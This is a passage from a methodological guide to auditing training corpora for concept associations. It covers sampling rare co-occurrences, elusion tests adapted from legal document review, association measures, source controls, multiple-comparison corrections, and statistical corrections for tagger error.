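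Standard statements about sample size can hide this problem. Legal reviewers have often relied on samples of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". The number comes from a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that quoting such a margin is just a way of stating the sample size. That margin applies to a concept present in half of all documents. For a concept present in 1% of them, the margin is smaller in percentage points but large relative to the estimate.

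Two concepts appear together much less often than either does alone. If each appears in 1% of documents and they are independent, one document in 10,000 contains both. In a sample of 10,000, a fivefold lift would produce about five joint cases instead of one. Five cases are enough to suggest an association if the auditor planned to test only this pair, because five or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the 95% interval for the lift runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, even if the prevalence of each concept is known exactly. Finding no joint cases would mean little, since that happens in 37% of such samples when the concepts are independent.

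Around 100 joint cases are needed to estimate the lift to within about 20%. The number of documents this takes rises steeply as the concepts become rarer:

| Prevalence of each concept | Joint cases per 10,000 documents if independent | Joint cases per 10,000 with a lift of 5 | Documents needed for 100 joint cases with a lift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 200,000 |
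| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20 million |

People could code 8,000 documents but not 20 million, so for rare pairs the auditor has to count machine tags across the corpus. The auditor also has to have people code separate samples of documents with both tags, one tag and neither. The last two samples are needed because the tagger will have missed some documents that belong in the first.

A small number of documents can sometimes change a model's behaviour. If 500 documents in a billion had such an effect, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 0.15% chance of including even one, and the auditor would need to sample about six million for a 95% chance. A clean sample of 3,000 is therefore almost no evidence that such documents are absent. To find them, the auditor has to search the whole corpus and needs some idea of what to search for.

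### Estimating what a tagger missed

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Software sets most of the documents aside, and the opposing party wants to know how many of those were relevant. In an *elusion test*, people check a random sample of the documents set aside. Elusion is the share that turn out to be relevant.

In an audit, the documents set aside are the ones the tagger left unflagged. With the numbers from the two-phase example, the test works like this:

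1. The tagger flags 10,000 of a million documents, and 80% of the flags are correct. It has found 8,000 true cases.
2. People find 6 cases in 3,000 unflagged documents, so elusion is 0.2%.
3. Applied to all 990,000 unflagged documents, 0.2% gives about 1,980 missed cases.
4. Recall is therefore 8,000/(8,000 + 1,980), or about 80%.

Elusion is the share of unflagged documents that are true cases, while recall is the share of true cases that were flagged, so an elusion of 0.2% does not mean that recall is 99.8%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* in which elusion is 5% and recall is only 55%.

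The 80% recall estimate is also quite uncertain, because it depends on six documents. The 95% interval for elusion is about 0.07% to 0.44%, which implies about 730 to 4,300 missed cases and a recall of 65% to 92%. If people checked 500 flagged documents, uncertainty about the 80% precision widens this recall range only slightly. Ahmadia and colleagues note that a sample of about 385 documents estimates recall to within five points only if all 385 are relevant. At 1% prevalence, a simple random sample would need about 38,500 documents to contain that many relevant ones.

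An elusion sample with no missed cases is evidence of high recall only if the tagger found many cases. If people had found no cases in the 3,000 unflagged documents, the upper limit on missed cases would be 990 by the rule of three, and recall would be at least 89%. But if the tagger had flagged only 100 documents, 80 of them correctly, the same sample result would give an upper limit of about 1,000 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 7%.

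Small samples also tend to make recall look too good. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25% and people check 100 documents from each side. The estimates average 31%, and some are 100% because the sample happens to contain no missed documents. He warns that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. He recommends reporting an interval. To calculate it, he simulates many possible numbers of relevant documents on each side, given what the samples contained, calculates recall each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. In the crime example, this gives about 66% to 91%.

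An auditor can narrow the interval without coding more documents if the tagger produces scores. Suppose 40,000 unflagged documents scored just below the threshold and contain 1,500 of the 1,980 missed cases. Coding 800 of these and 2,200 of the other unflagged documents would cut the standard error of the estimated number missed from about 810 to 530. A simple random sample would need more than twice as many documents to do the same.

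Coding errors matter more here than in most samples. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, found that a well-designed probability sample allows a fair comparison of search methods even when human judgements are imperfect, but an estimate of how many cases one tagger missed is more sensitive to coding errors. If coders wrongly marked 0.1% of the unflagged documents as crime, three of the six cases would be mistakes, and true recall would be about 89%. A second person should therefore check each apparent miss.

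Coders may also judge documents differently if they know the tagger rejected them. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a US court order that later cases have followed, deals with this by mixing three samples:

- 500 documents that the review had accepted as relevant
- 500 that human reviewers had rejected
- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review

An expert codes all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from, and each group's results are then scaled up by its size, which is inverse-probability weighting. The order also covers whether the missed documents are important or marginal. An auditor should do the same, and check whether the missed cases have something in common, such as a nationality.

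When a person or a stronger model checks the tagger's flags and discards some of them, the rejected documents are easy to overlook in estimating recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post published by an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents. Sampling only the unreviewed documents gives an estimated recall of 76%, but sampling the accepted and rejected documents as well lowers the estimate to 37%, mainly because reviewers had wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents.

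According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, something similar happened in a 2026 comparison by the law firm Redgrave, which used 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. ACEDS reports that the human-led review's estimated recall was 100% based on an elusion sample, but 64% based on a blind check of a random sample from the whole collection. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a dispute over insulin prices in which a US judge ordered a company to sample the full set of documents instead of relying on its proposed elusion set. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend sampling the whole reviewed collection. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software, while the ACEDS post was written by someone who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, so the recommendation has support on both sides of these disputes.

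Even a sample of the full collection can't reveal relevant documents that were excluded before the collection was assembled. If a keyword search finds 50% of the relevant documents and a tagger then finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. An auditor who runs a tagger only on documents containing crime words would have to draw the elusion sample from the whole corpus to find out what the keyword search missed.

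## Searching the tags for unexpected associations

Once a tagger has labelled the whole corpus, the auditor can count how many documents carry each pair of tags and compare that count with the number expected by chance. Deciding which of several hundred million pairs to investigate is harder than counting them, because some measures hide strong associations, some associations come from a single website, and many are coincidences.

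### Four ways to measure an association

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents. Tag A is on 1,000 of them, tag B is on 2,000, and 120 documents have both.

| | With B | Without B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Without A | 1,880 | 97,120 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

If the tags were independent, 20 of the A documents (2%) would also have B. The table below gives four common measures of the difference between 20 and 120. *P*(A) is the share of documents with A, and *P*(A,B) is the share with both.

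| Measure | Formula | Value if independent | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | *P*(A,B) / (*P*(A) × *P*(B)) | 1 | 6 |
| Odds ratio | (both × neither) / (A only × B only) | 1 | 7.0 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log<sub>2</sub>(lift) | 0 | 2.58 |
| Normalised PMI (NPMI) | PMI / −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(A,B) | 0 | 0.27 |

Lift is the easiest to interpret. It compares the share of documents with A that also have B (12%) with the share of all documents that have B (2%). The odds ratio compares the odds of B when A is present (120 to 880) with the odds when A is absent (1,880 to 97,120). PMI is lift on a logarithmic scale. NPMI rescales PMI to run from −1, for tags that never occur together, to 1, for tags that only occur together.

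NPMI measures how close two tags are to always appearing together, so a sixfold association scores only 0.27. Jiang and colleagues used cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8 when searching for correlations. To reach 0.6, A and B would need about 488 joint documents, a lift of 24. Stereotypes rarely come close. A nationality that appears beside crime three times as often as expected, in 0.3% of documents instead of 0.1%, has an NPMI of only 0.19. An auditor who searched only for high NPMI would miss that association.

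Very common tags can have the opposite problem. Monson's FineWeb Concept Atlas reports that "matter-of-fact" is on 83.58% of chunks, "Informational" is on 79.82%, and both are on 75.53%. The lift is only 1.13, but the NPMI is 0.44. Ranking by NPMI would therefore put this unremarkable pair well above the sixfold association between A and B. Ranking by lift would put it near the bottom, partly because a tag as common as "matter-of-fact" cannot have a lift above 1.2 with any other tag.

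PMI and lift favour rare tags. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, keeps the odds ratio at 16 and changes only how common the two events are. PMI rises from 0.68 (a lift of 1.6) when each event has a probability of 50% to 3.96 (a lift of 15.5) when each has a probability of 0.1%. The choice of measure therefore affects which kinds of tags rank highest. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) also describes this problem for gender associations in image labels.

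Rare tags also have small counts. If chance predicts 0.01 joint documents and the auditor finds one, the lift is 100. Williams describes a remedy from drug safety, where analysts search reports for drugs that appear with a side effect more often than expected. The method, called shrinkage, starts by assuming that most pairs are unrelated and pulls estimates based on little data toward a lift of 1. A crude version adds 1 to both the observed and the expected count. The lift of 100 then falls to about 2 (2/1.01), while the lift of 6 falls only to about 5.8 (121/21).

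For most audits, a sensible default is to rank pairs of tags by lift after shrinkage, leaving out pairs that occur together in too few documents. The odds ratio is a useful second ranking for common tags. NPMI is better for finding tags that almost always occur together, such as those for a stock phrase and the one kind of document that contains it.

### Controlling for source

Now suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 documents come from one website, which has 900 of the A documents and 700 of the B documents. The auditor can calculate the joint cases expected by chance separately for the website and for everything else:

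| | Documents | With A | With B | Joint cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The website | 5,000 | 900 | 700 | 126.0 |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 100 | 1,300 | 1.4 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 127.4 |

In general, the expected number is the sum over sources *s* of

*n*<sub>A,*s*</sub> × *n*<sub>B,*s*</sub> / *n*<sub>*s*</sub>

where *n*<sub>*s*</sub> is the number of documents from that source, and the other two terms are the numbers with A and with B.

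The auditor found 120 documents with both A and B, slightly fewer than the 127 expected if A and B were independent within each source. The difference could be due to chance, so the sixfold association disappears once source is taken into account. It arose because A and B are both common on one website, even though that site's documents with A are no more likely than its other documents to have B.

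The total can still hide an association in part of the corpus. If 100 of the 120 joint cases were on the website, the 20 elsewhere would be about 15 times the number expected there. The auditor should check each large source separately as well as the total.

Dividing the corpus too finely makes the control meaningless. If every document is its own source, the expected number of joint cases always equals the observed number, so no association can be detected. Websites or component datasets usually make better groups than individual pages. Auditors can also control for other properties, such as a document's topic or format. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers name the properties to hold constant while a statistical model selects SAE features.

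### Why a model may still learn it

An association still matters if it comes from one source, because in ordinary pretraining the model gets the text without a source label. Across the whole corpus, 12% of documents with A also have B, compared with 2% of all documents. A model that has just processed A will therefore predict its training text better if it raises the probability of B. Even without a label, A is a strong clue to the source, since 90% of documents with A come from the website.

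Two studies of metadata in pretraining support this. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned more efficiently when each document began with its web address. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source, so knowing the source helps a model predict text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that training with metadata made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. Models trained without metadata apparently get better at this because they have to work out those properties from the text.

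Experiments also provide direct evidence that models learn such associations. Besides their experiment with synthetic examples, Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on classifying the sentiment of tweets, using prompts reworded with synonyms. The model was right 85% of the time when the prompts followed sentence patterns from that task and 48% when they followed patterns from other tasks. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that text classifiers learn shortcuts between whole concepts and labels, such as linking music in film reviews to positive sentiment.

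Controlling for source still helps developers choose a remedy. If the association comes from one website, they can use less of that website in training. If it persists within many sources, removing one of them will not help much.

### A test with planted correlations

Nobody knows the full list of associations in a real corpus, so it is hard to tell how many a search has missed. Jiang and colleagues therefore planted some. They took 990 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text from many sources, and added 10 that a language model had written. They used three kinds of planted text:

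- Croatian text with many emojis
- discussions of baseball rules in slang
- conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone, which link economics both to a style and to a political slant

They labelled the texts with SAE features and looked for pairs of features that had a high NPMI but names with little similarity in meaning. The similarity filter removes obvious pairs, such as "dog" and "pet". They also ignored features with purely syntactic names. In real datasets, they could also discard pairs that mostly activated on the same or neighbouring words, since the features in these pairs often described the same thing.

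This method recovered all the planted correlations. It also worked in a corpus of 10,000 texts, where Jiang and colleagues varied the planted share from 0.1% to 1%. But they identified the relevant pairs with keywords chosen in advance, and they counted a feature named for Russian or Slavic text as finding the Croatian text. An auditor would not have these keywords and would need to spot the relevant pairs in a longer list. When fewer texts were planted, a smaller share of the listed pairs was relevant.

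As a comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model 1,000 texts at a time and asked for up to 10 correlations between meaningfully different features. Its answers changed when they shuffled the texts, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. For the larger corpus, they counted how many of 10 batches led the model to each planted correlation:

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
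|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because the language model could give only 10 answers per batch. Jiang and colleagues mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash for such tasks, and stronger models are now available. Combining the answers from all batches would also have found all four correlations at 0.5%, although an auditor would have had to pick them out of up to 100 suggestions.

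The planted correlations were also the kind that NPMI detects best. If Croatian and emojis each appear in 10 of 1,000 texts, and they are the same 10, the NPMI is 1. If emojis also appear in 20 other texts, the NPMI falls to 0.76, which is below the 0.8 cutoff that Jiang and colleagues used on the larger corpus. The experiment therefore shows that SAE labels can reveal a rare but nearly perfect association, though it gives little evidence about whether they would reveal a nationality that appears beside crime three times as often as expected.

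The similarity filter could also hide stereotypes. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding model, which itself learned from human text. If that model has picked up a stereotype, it may rate the name of a group and the name of a crime as similar, and the filter would then discard the pair as obvious. An auditor looking for stereotypes should review some of the discarded pairs, particularly those that involve groups of people.

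### Associations in comments and training text

Jiang and colleagues also ran the search on 5,000 texts from CivilComments, a public set of internet comments, and 5,000 from the Pile. (The same method found the link between mathematics prompts and "I hope it is correct" in the fine-tuning data for the model Tulu 3.) To check the results, they renamed the features in each pair, had a language model judge separately whether each concept was present in a sample of texts, and recalculated NPMI. Pairs from the SAE generally scored higher than those from a language model or a topic model, an older method that infers topics from words that occur together.

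In CivilComments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion. The judge confirmed most of these broader links. They could reflect insults aimed at racial, gender or religious groups, but a comment that objects to racism might also activate both kinds of feature. Someone therefore has to read the comments before describing the association as hostility.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar link in CivilComments using a different method. They had a language model propose patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for certain words, and checked which patterns were associated with comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Six of the 10 patterns they kept contained words for demographic groups, and these covered all eight identities marked in the data except male and female. When they ranked single words by PMI, the top 10 were all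 insults and included none of the identities. Insults probably ranked higher because they rarely appear in polite comments, while words for religions and ethnic groups often do. If so, this is a practical example of a measure hiding the association an auditor would care about most.

The two main associations found in the Pile came from its sources. Question-and-answer features occurred with software features because the Pile includes many discussions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Biographical features occurred with features for categories because Wikipedia articles list their categories at the end. Jiang and colleagues worked this out by reading the texts where both features were active. Calculating the associations within each source would have pointed to the same explanation and shown whether any association remained outside those two sites.

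Jiang and colleagues write that a language model failed to discover similar links, but their appendix shows that it found one. Several of its suggestions paired programming with a question-and-answer format, and one had a verified NPMI of 0.84. The model was less dependable on CivilComments, where it suggested that criticism of the media occurred with discussion of Russian interference in elections. The judge found no comment in its sample that contained both. It is therefore reasonable to get ideas by having a language model read batches of text, provided the auditor then counts how often each suggested pair occurs together.

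### Hundreds of millions of comparisons

The 33,732 concepts in the library that Monson and colleagues describe make about 569 million pairs:

33,732 × 33,731 / 2 = 568,907,046

The usual 5% significance test flags a pair of tags if independent tags would produce an association at least as strong as the observed one no more than 5% of the time. Even if every pair were independent, the test would flag about 28 million of them.

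Choosing the pairs with the largest lifts does not solve this. If chance predicted one joint document for each of the 569 million pairs, about 63 pairs would still have 10 or more by luck alone. An auditor who chose pairs by lift would report these coincidences as tenfold or greater associations.

*Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2011) compares several corrections. The strictest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 569 million pairs, a 5% level becomes about 9 in 100 billion. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it discards many weaker associations that are real.

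*False-discovery control* limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports. At a 5% level, a list of 10,000 pairs would contain at most about 500 false ones on average. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the *n* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *i* × 0.05 / *n*

It then accepts that pair and every pair ranked above it. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method accepts the first three. Bonferroni uses 0.01 for every test and accepts only the first. Liu and colleagues prefer false-discovery control for exploratory searches, where a follow-up can remove the remaining mistakes.

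A permutation test shuffles one set of labels many times and repeats the search after each shuffle to estimate what chance alone would produce. Liu and colleagues hid a moderately strong association in each of 100 artificial datasets. A permutation test found it in nearly all of them and a Bonferroni correction found it in 44, but the permutation test could take tens of times as long. In a corpus audit, the test can correct for source as well as for the number of pairs if the auditor shuffles a tag only among documents from the same source.

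Correcting for multiple comparisons is not enough in a very large corpus, because even trivial associations become significant. The FineWeb Concept Atlas has about 95 million chunks. For two tags that each appear on 1% of chunks, a lift of 1.07 would pass even the Bonferroni correction. The calculation also treats chunks from the same document as independent, so the true p-values would be larger. An auditor should set a minimum lift in advance, based on what would matter for the model, and require pairs to meet it as well as pass the corrected significance test.

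### Replicating a finding

Another safeguard is to search half of the corpus and test the results on the other half. If the search produces 2,000 candidates, the auditor needs to correct for only 2,000 tests in the second half. The Bonferroni cutoff is then 0.000025, which is far easier to meet than 9 in 100 billion. The 63 coincidences would mostly disappear, because the number of joint documents expected by chance would again be only one for each.

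The auditor should report the lift from the second half. The first estimate is usually too high, since a pair is more likely to become a candidate if luck has inflated its count.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, splitting the data gave the fewest false findings but also missed the most real ones. Each half has fewer joint cases, which can make p-values several orders of magnitude larger. This matters little for a pair with thousands of joint documents. For a rare pair, the auditor may do better to search the whole corpus with false-discovery control and look for new data to confirm the result.

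An association can replicate simply because chunks of the same document, or copies of the same news story, are in both halves of the corpus. The auditor can avoid most of this by removing duplicates and then assigning each website entirely to one half. Splitting by website also tests whether the association extends beyond the sites where the auditor found it.

Ravuru and Srivastava combined most of these precautions when they looked for shortcuts in MNLI, a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They drew 5,000 examples and split them in half. In the first half, they built a two-by-two table for each pattern and label, applied false-discovery control, and required a minimum odds ratio and a minimum number of examples. Patterns that passed had to pass again in the second half. In a separate run on preference data about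 following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. They note that this could mean the data had no such patterns or that their code could not express them.

After filtering and removing overlapping ones, they kept 10 patterns from MNLI and checked whether two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on them. To test this, they had another model rewrite examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the predicted probability of the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no".

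*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that researchers who generate hypotheses from text at scale should also test them at scale. The best way to confirm the few associations an auditor plans to report is to test them on fresh data, such as a later web crawl or documents from sites outside the original sample. People should code at least some of this data, because a tagger that wrongly links two concepts will make the same mistake in both halves of the corpus and in the new data.

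## How tagging errors distort correlations and how human coding corrects them

A larger corpus reduces chance variation but not a tagger's error rate. A tagger that wrongly marks 2% of a small sample will also wrongly mark about 2% of a corpus of a trillion tokens. How these errors affect the correlation between two concepts depends on whether errors in tagging one concept are equally common in texts with and without the other.

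### Errors that weaken an association

Suppose concept B appears in 20% of texts with concept A and in 4% of other texts, a fivefold ratio. The tagger finds 80% of the texts that contain B (its recall, or sensitivity) and wrongly tags 2% of those that don't. Both rates are the same whether or not A is present.

| | Texts with A | Texts without A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain B | 20% | 4% | 5.0 |
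| Correctly tagged with B | 16% | 3.2% | 5.0 |
| Wrongly tagged with B | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.8 |
| All texts tagged with B | 17.6% | 5.1% | 3.4 |

False tags shrink the fivefold ratio to 3.4 by adding a similar amount to each group's rate, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Missed cases alone would leave the ratio at 5, because they reduce both rates by a fifth. False tags distort the ratio much more when B is rare. If B were in 0.5% of texts in one group and 0.1% in the other, the same tagger would reduce the fivefold ratio to 1.15, and a search that requires a minimum lift would probably discard the pair.

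Mistakes in tagging A weaken the association further because they put some texts in the wrong group. If A is in 5% of texts and its tagger has the same error rates, about a third of the texts tagged with A don't contain it. The ratio in the main example then falls from 3.4 to 2.6.

An auditor who knows the error rates for B can reverse the calculation. Subtracting the 2% false-positive rate from 17.6% and dividing by 0.78 (0.80 − 0.02) gives the true 20%, and the same steps turn 5.12% into 4%. This works only if the error rates are the same in both groups.

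### Errors that create an association

Differential error occurs when a tagger's error rate for one concept depends on whether another concept is present. Suppose concept B appears in 5% of texts with concept A and 5% of texts without it, so the two are not associated. The tagger finds 80% of true cases of B in both groups, but it wrongly tags B in 10% of the texts that have A and lack B, compared with 2% of the texts that lack both. It will therefore tag B in 13.5% of texts with A and 5.9% of texts without A, a ratio of about 2.3.

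This tagger would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test. If A is in 5% of texts, it labels nearly 97% of all texts correctly.

A tagger that has learned a stereotype could easily err this way. Language models learn from text much like the text auditors examine, so a nationality that often appears beside crime can become a clue that a text is about crime. Suppose ambiguous wording such as "He was away for three years" is four times as likely in texts about crime as in others. If the tagger has learned that 5% of texts concern crime, the sentence raises the probability to 17%, and a tagger with a 50% threshold leaves it untagged. If the tagger has learned that 25% of texts mentioning Norwegians concern crime, the same sentence about a Norwegian reaches 57% and gets the tag. The auditor may then find an association in the corpus that came from the tagger's training data.

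Differential error can also hide an association. In the fivefold example, suppose the tagger finds only 20% of true cases when A is present, as could happen with feature absorption in an SAE. The ratio of tagged texts drops to 1.1.

### A toxicity classifier with 92% accuracy

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, give a real example. They used 448,000 comments from CivilComments, which people had coded for toxicity and for whether the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. They compared the human codes with labels collected in November 2022 from Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective is older and purpose-built, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current language models. However, its accuracy of 92% and F1 of 0.79 would satisfy many researchers.

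Perspective wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed an identity. The correlation between disclosure and this kind of mistake was only 0.12, but it was enough to change two conclusions:

- **A false discovery.** When TeBlunthuis and colleagues used likes and identity disclosure to predict toxicity, Perspective's labels showed a small negative effect of likes. The human codes showed no detectable effect.
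- **A missed relationship.** When they used likes and toxicity to predict identity disclosure, Perspective's labels suggested that likes had no direct relationship with disclosure after allowing for toxicity. The human codes showed that they did.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that in a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable, random tagging errors can only weaken an association. With more variables, even random errors can make an association look stronger than it is. Researchers often overlook this and assume that tagging errors always weaken a result, so that any association they find must be real.

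An auditor could run into this when controlling for a property that a machine has labelled. Suppose 10% of texts are crime reports, and A and B each appear in 20% of the reports and 1% of other texts, independently within both groups. Controlling perfectly for crime reports would give a lift of 1. If a tagger finds 80% of the reports and mislabels 2% of other texts as reports, the lift after controlling is about 1.4, because the tagger has put some texts in the wrong group.

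Reporting a classifier's accuracy does not correct the distortions its errors cause. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that 85% of 48 studies that used trained text classifiers between 2013 and 2021 reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classification errors.

### Why a more accurate tagger can be worse

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate whether a new antibiotic caused an adverse event. The true effect was 1.0 (on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses). They compared three ways of labelling the records:

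| Labelling errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random: any label has a 15% chance of being wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events among treated patients and 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events among treated patients and 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels gave the least biased estimate. Of the two sets with nearly equal accuracy, one made the drug look safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

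Yang and Wang also had eight language models relabel the texts from two published studies. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. The programme's effect was 0.44 when people scored the pupils' essays, and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models did. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73), but Gemma-3-27B's gave the effect closest to the human estimate despite a lower correlation (0.65).

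The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned Russian officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, reversed this finding, so a researcher who had used only one model could have published either conclusion, depending on the model. The reversal doesn't prove that those two models were wrong, because the task was quite ambiguous and the original labels came from crowd workers.

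*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can still produce arbitrary bias if its errors are related to the variables under study. The warning is somewhat too strong for common concepts, since mislabeling 5% of texts can change a concept's measured share by at most five percentage points. But if a concept appears in 1% of texts, the wrong labels could outnumber the true cases five to one.

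### Correcting a prevalence

Human coders can measure a tagger's errors in a reference sample, a probability sample of texts that trained people have coded. An auditor can then use all the tags and subtract the average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a prevalence, the formula is

corrected prevalence = tagged share of the whole corpus + (human share − tagged share) in the reference sample

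Suppose a tagger marks 6.3% of the corpus as containing crime. In the reference sample, it marks 6.0%, while human coders find crime in 4.5%. The tagger therefore overcounts by 1.5 percentage points, and the corrected prevalence is 6.3% − 1.5% = 4.8%.

The auditor could simply report the human figure of 4.5%, but that would waste information. The tagger marked slightly fewer texts in the sample than in the corpus, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly less crime. The corrected estimate allows for this. It is also more precise if the tagger is reasonably good. Its 95% interval is

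corrected prevalence ± 1.96 × √(σ<sub>d</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>f</sub>²/*N*)

where σ<sub>d</sub>² is the variance of the difference between the tag and the human code, σ<sub>f</sub>² is the variance of the tags, and *n* and *N* are the numbers of texts in the reference sample and the corpus. The corpus is so large that the last term hardly matters. Suppose the sample has 2,000 texts, of which the tagger marks 120 and people mark 90, with 75 in common. Tag and code then differ on 60 texts, and the interval is 4.0% to 5.6%. The human codes alone would give 3.6% to 5.4%, and people would have to code about 2,900 texts to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

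This method assumes that the human codes are right, that the reference sample represents the corpus, and that the tagger did not learn from that sample. A tagger that had learned from it would make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere. The method doesn't require the tagger to be accurate or its errors to be random.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use a similar correction but give every text its own corrected code, which researchers can then put into a regression. They call the method design-based supervised learning (DSL). The corrected code for text *i* is

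*g*<sub>*i*</sub> + (*R*<sub>*i*</sub> / π<sub>*i*</sub>) × (*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is a prediction of the human code, based on the tag and anything else known about the text, such as its source. *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, π<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that they would code it, and *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is their code.

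Most texts have no human code, so the second part is zero and their corrected code is just the prediction. Suppose people code one text in 500, and one of the coded texts has a prediction of 0.9 for crime but contains none. Its corrected code is 0.9 + 500 × (0 − 0.9) = −449.1. A negative code makes no sense for a single text, but it also offsets similar mistakes in about 499 unchecked texts. Over the whole corpus, the corrections average out to the right amount.

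Egami and colleagues produce the predictions by fitting a small statistical model to the human-coded texts. They divide the texts into groups and predict each group with a model fitted to the others, so that no text's own human code influences its prediction. A poor model makes the results less precise but does not bias them in large samples. If the auditor draws a simple random sample and uses the raw tags as predictions, the average corrected code equals the prevalence estimate from prediction-powered inference.

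DSL requires the auditor to know each text's probability of being selected for human coding, which must be above zero for every text. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, a nominal 95% confidence interval from the uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correcting an association

When the auditor can identify A without error, as with a website or an exact word, they can deal with differential error by correcting B separately in texts with and without A. Applying one overall correction to both groups would leave that error in place. The table below shows the separate corrections for the tagger that created a ratio of 2.3, using human codes for 1,000 texts from each group.

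| | Texts with A | Texts without A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged with B, whole corpus | 13.5% | 5.9% | 2.3 |
| Tagged with B, reference sample | 13.2% | 6.1% | 2.2 |
| Human codes, reference sample | 4.8% | 5.2% | 0.9 |
| Corrected share | 5.1% | 5.0% | 1.0 |

The correction removes the false association, but it adds noise because the tagger is so unreliable on texts with A. If the tagger and the human coders agree on 38 positive texts in that group, the corrected share has an interval of 3.2% to 7.0%, compared with 3.5% to 6.1% from the human codes alone.

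*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by multiplying the tags by a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which uses them fully. The method uses the weight that minimises the expected error. Here that weight would be about 0.28, and the interval would narrow to 3.7–6.1%.

More often, A is also a machine tag. People then have to code both concepts in the same texts, and the auditor corrects three shares: A, B, and both together. For example:

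| | Tags, whole corpus | Tags, sample | Human codes, sample | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| B | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Both | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Lift | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

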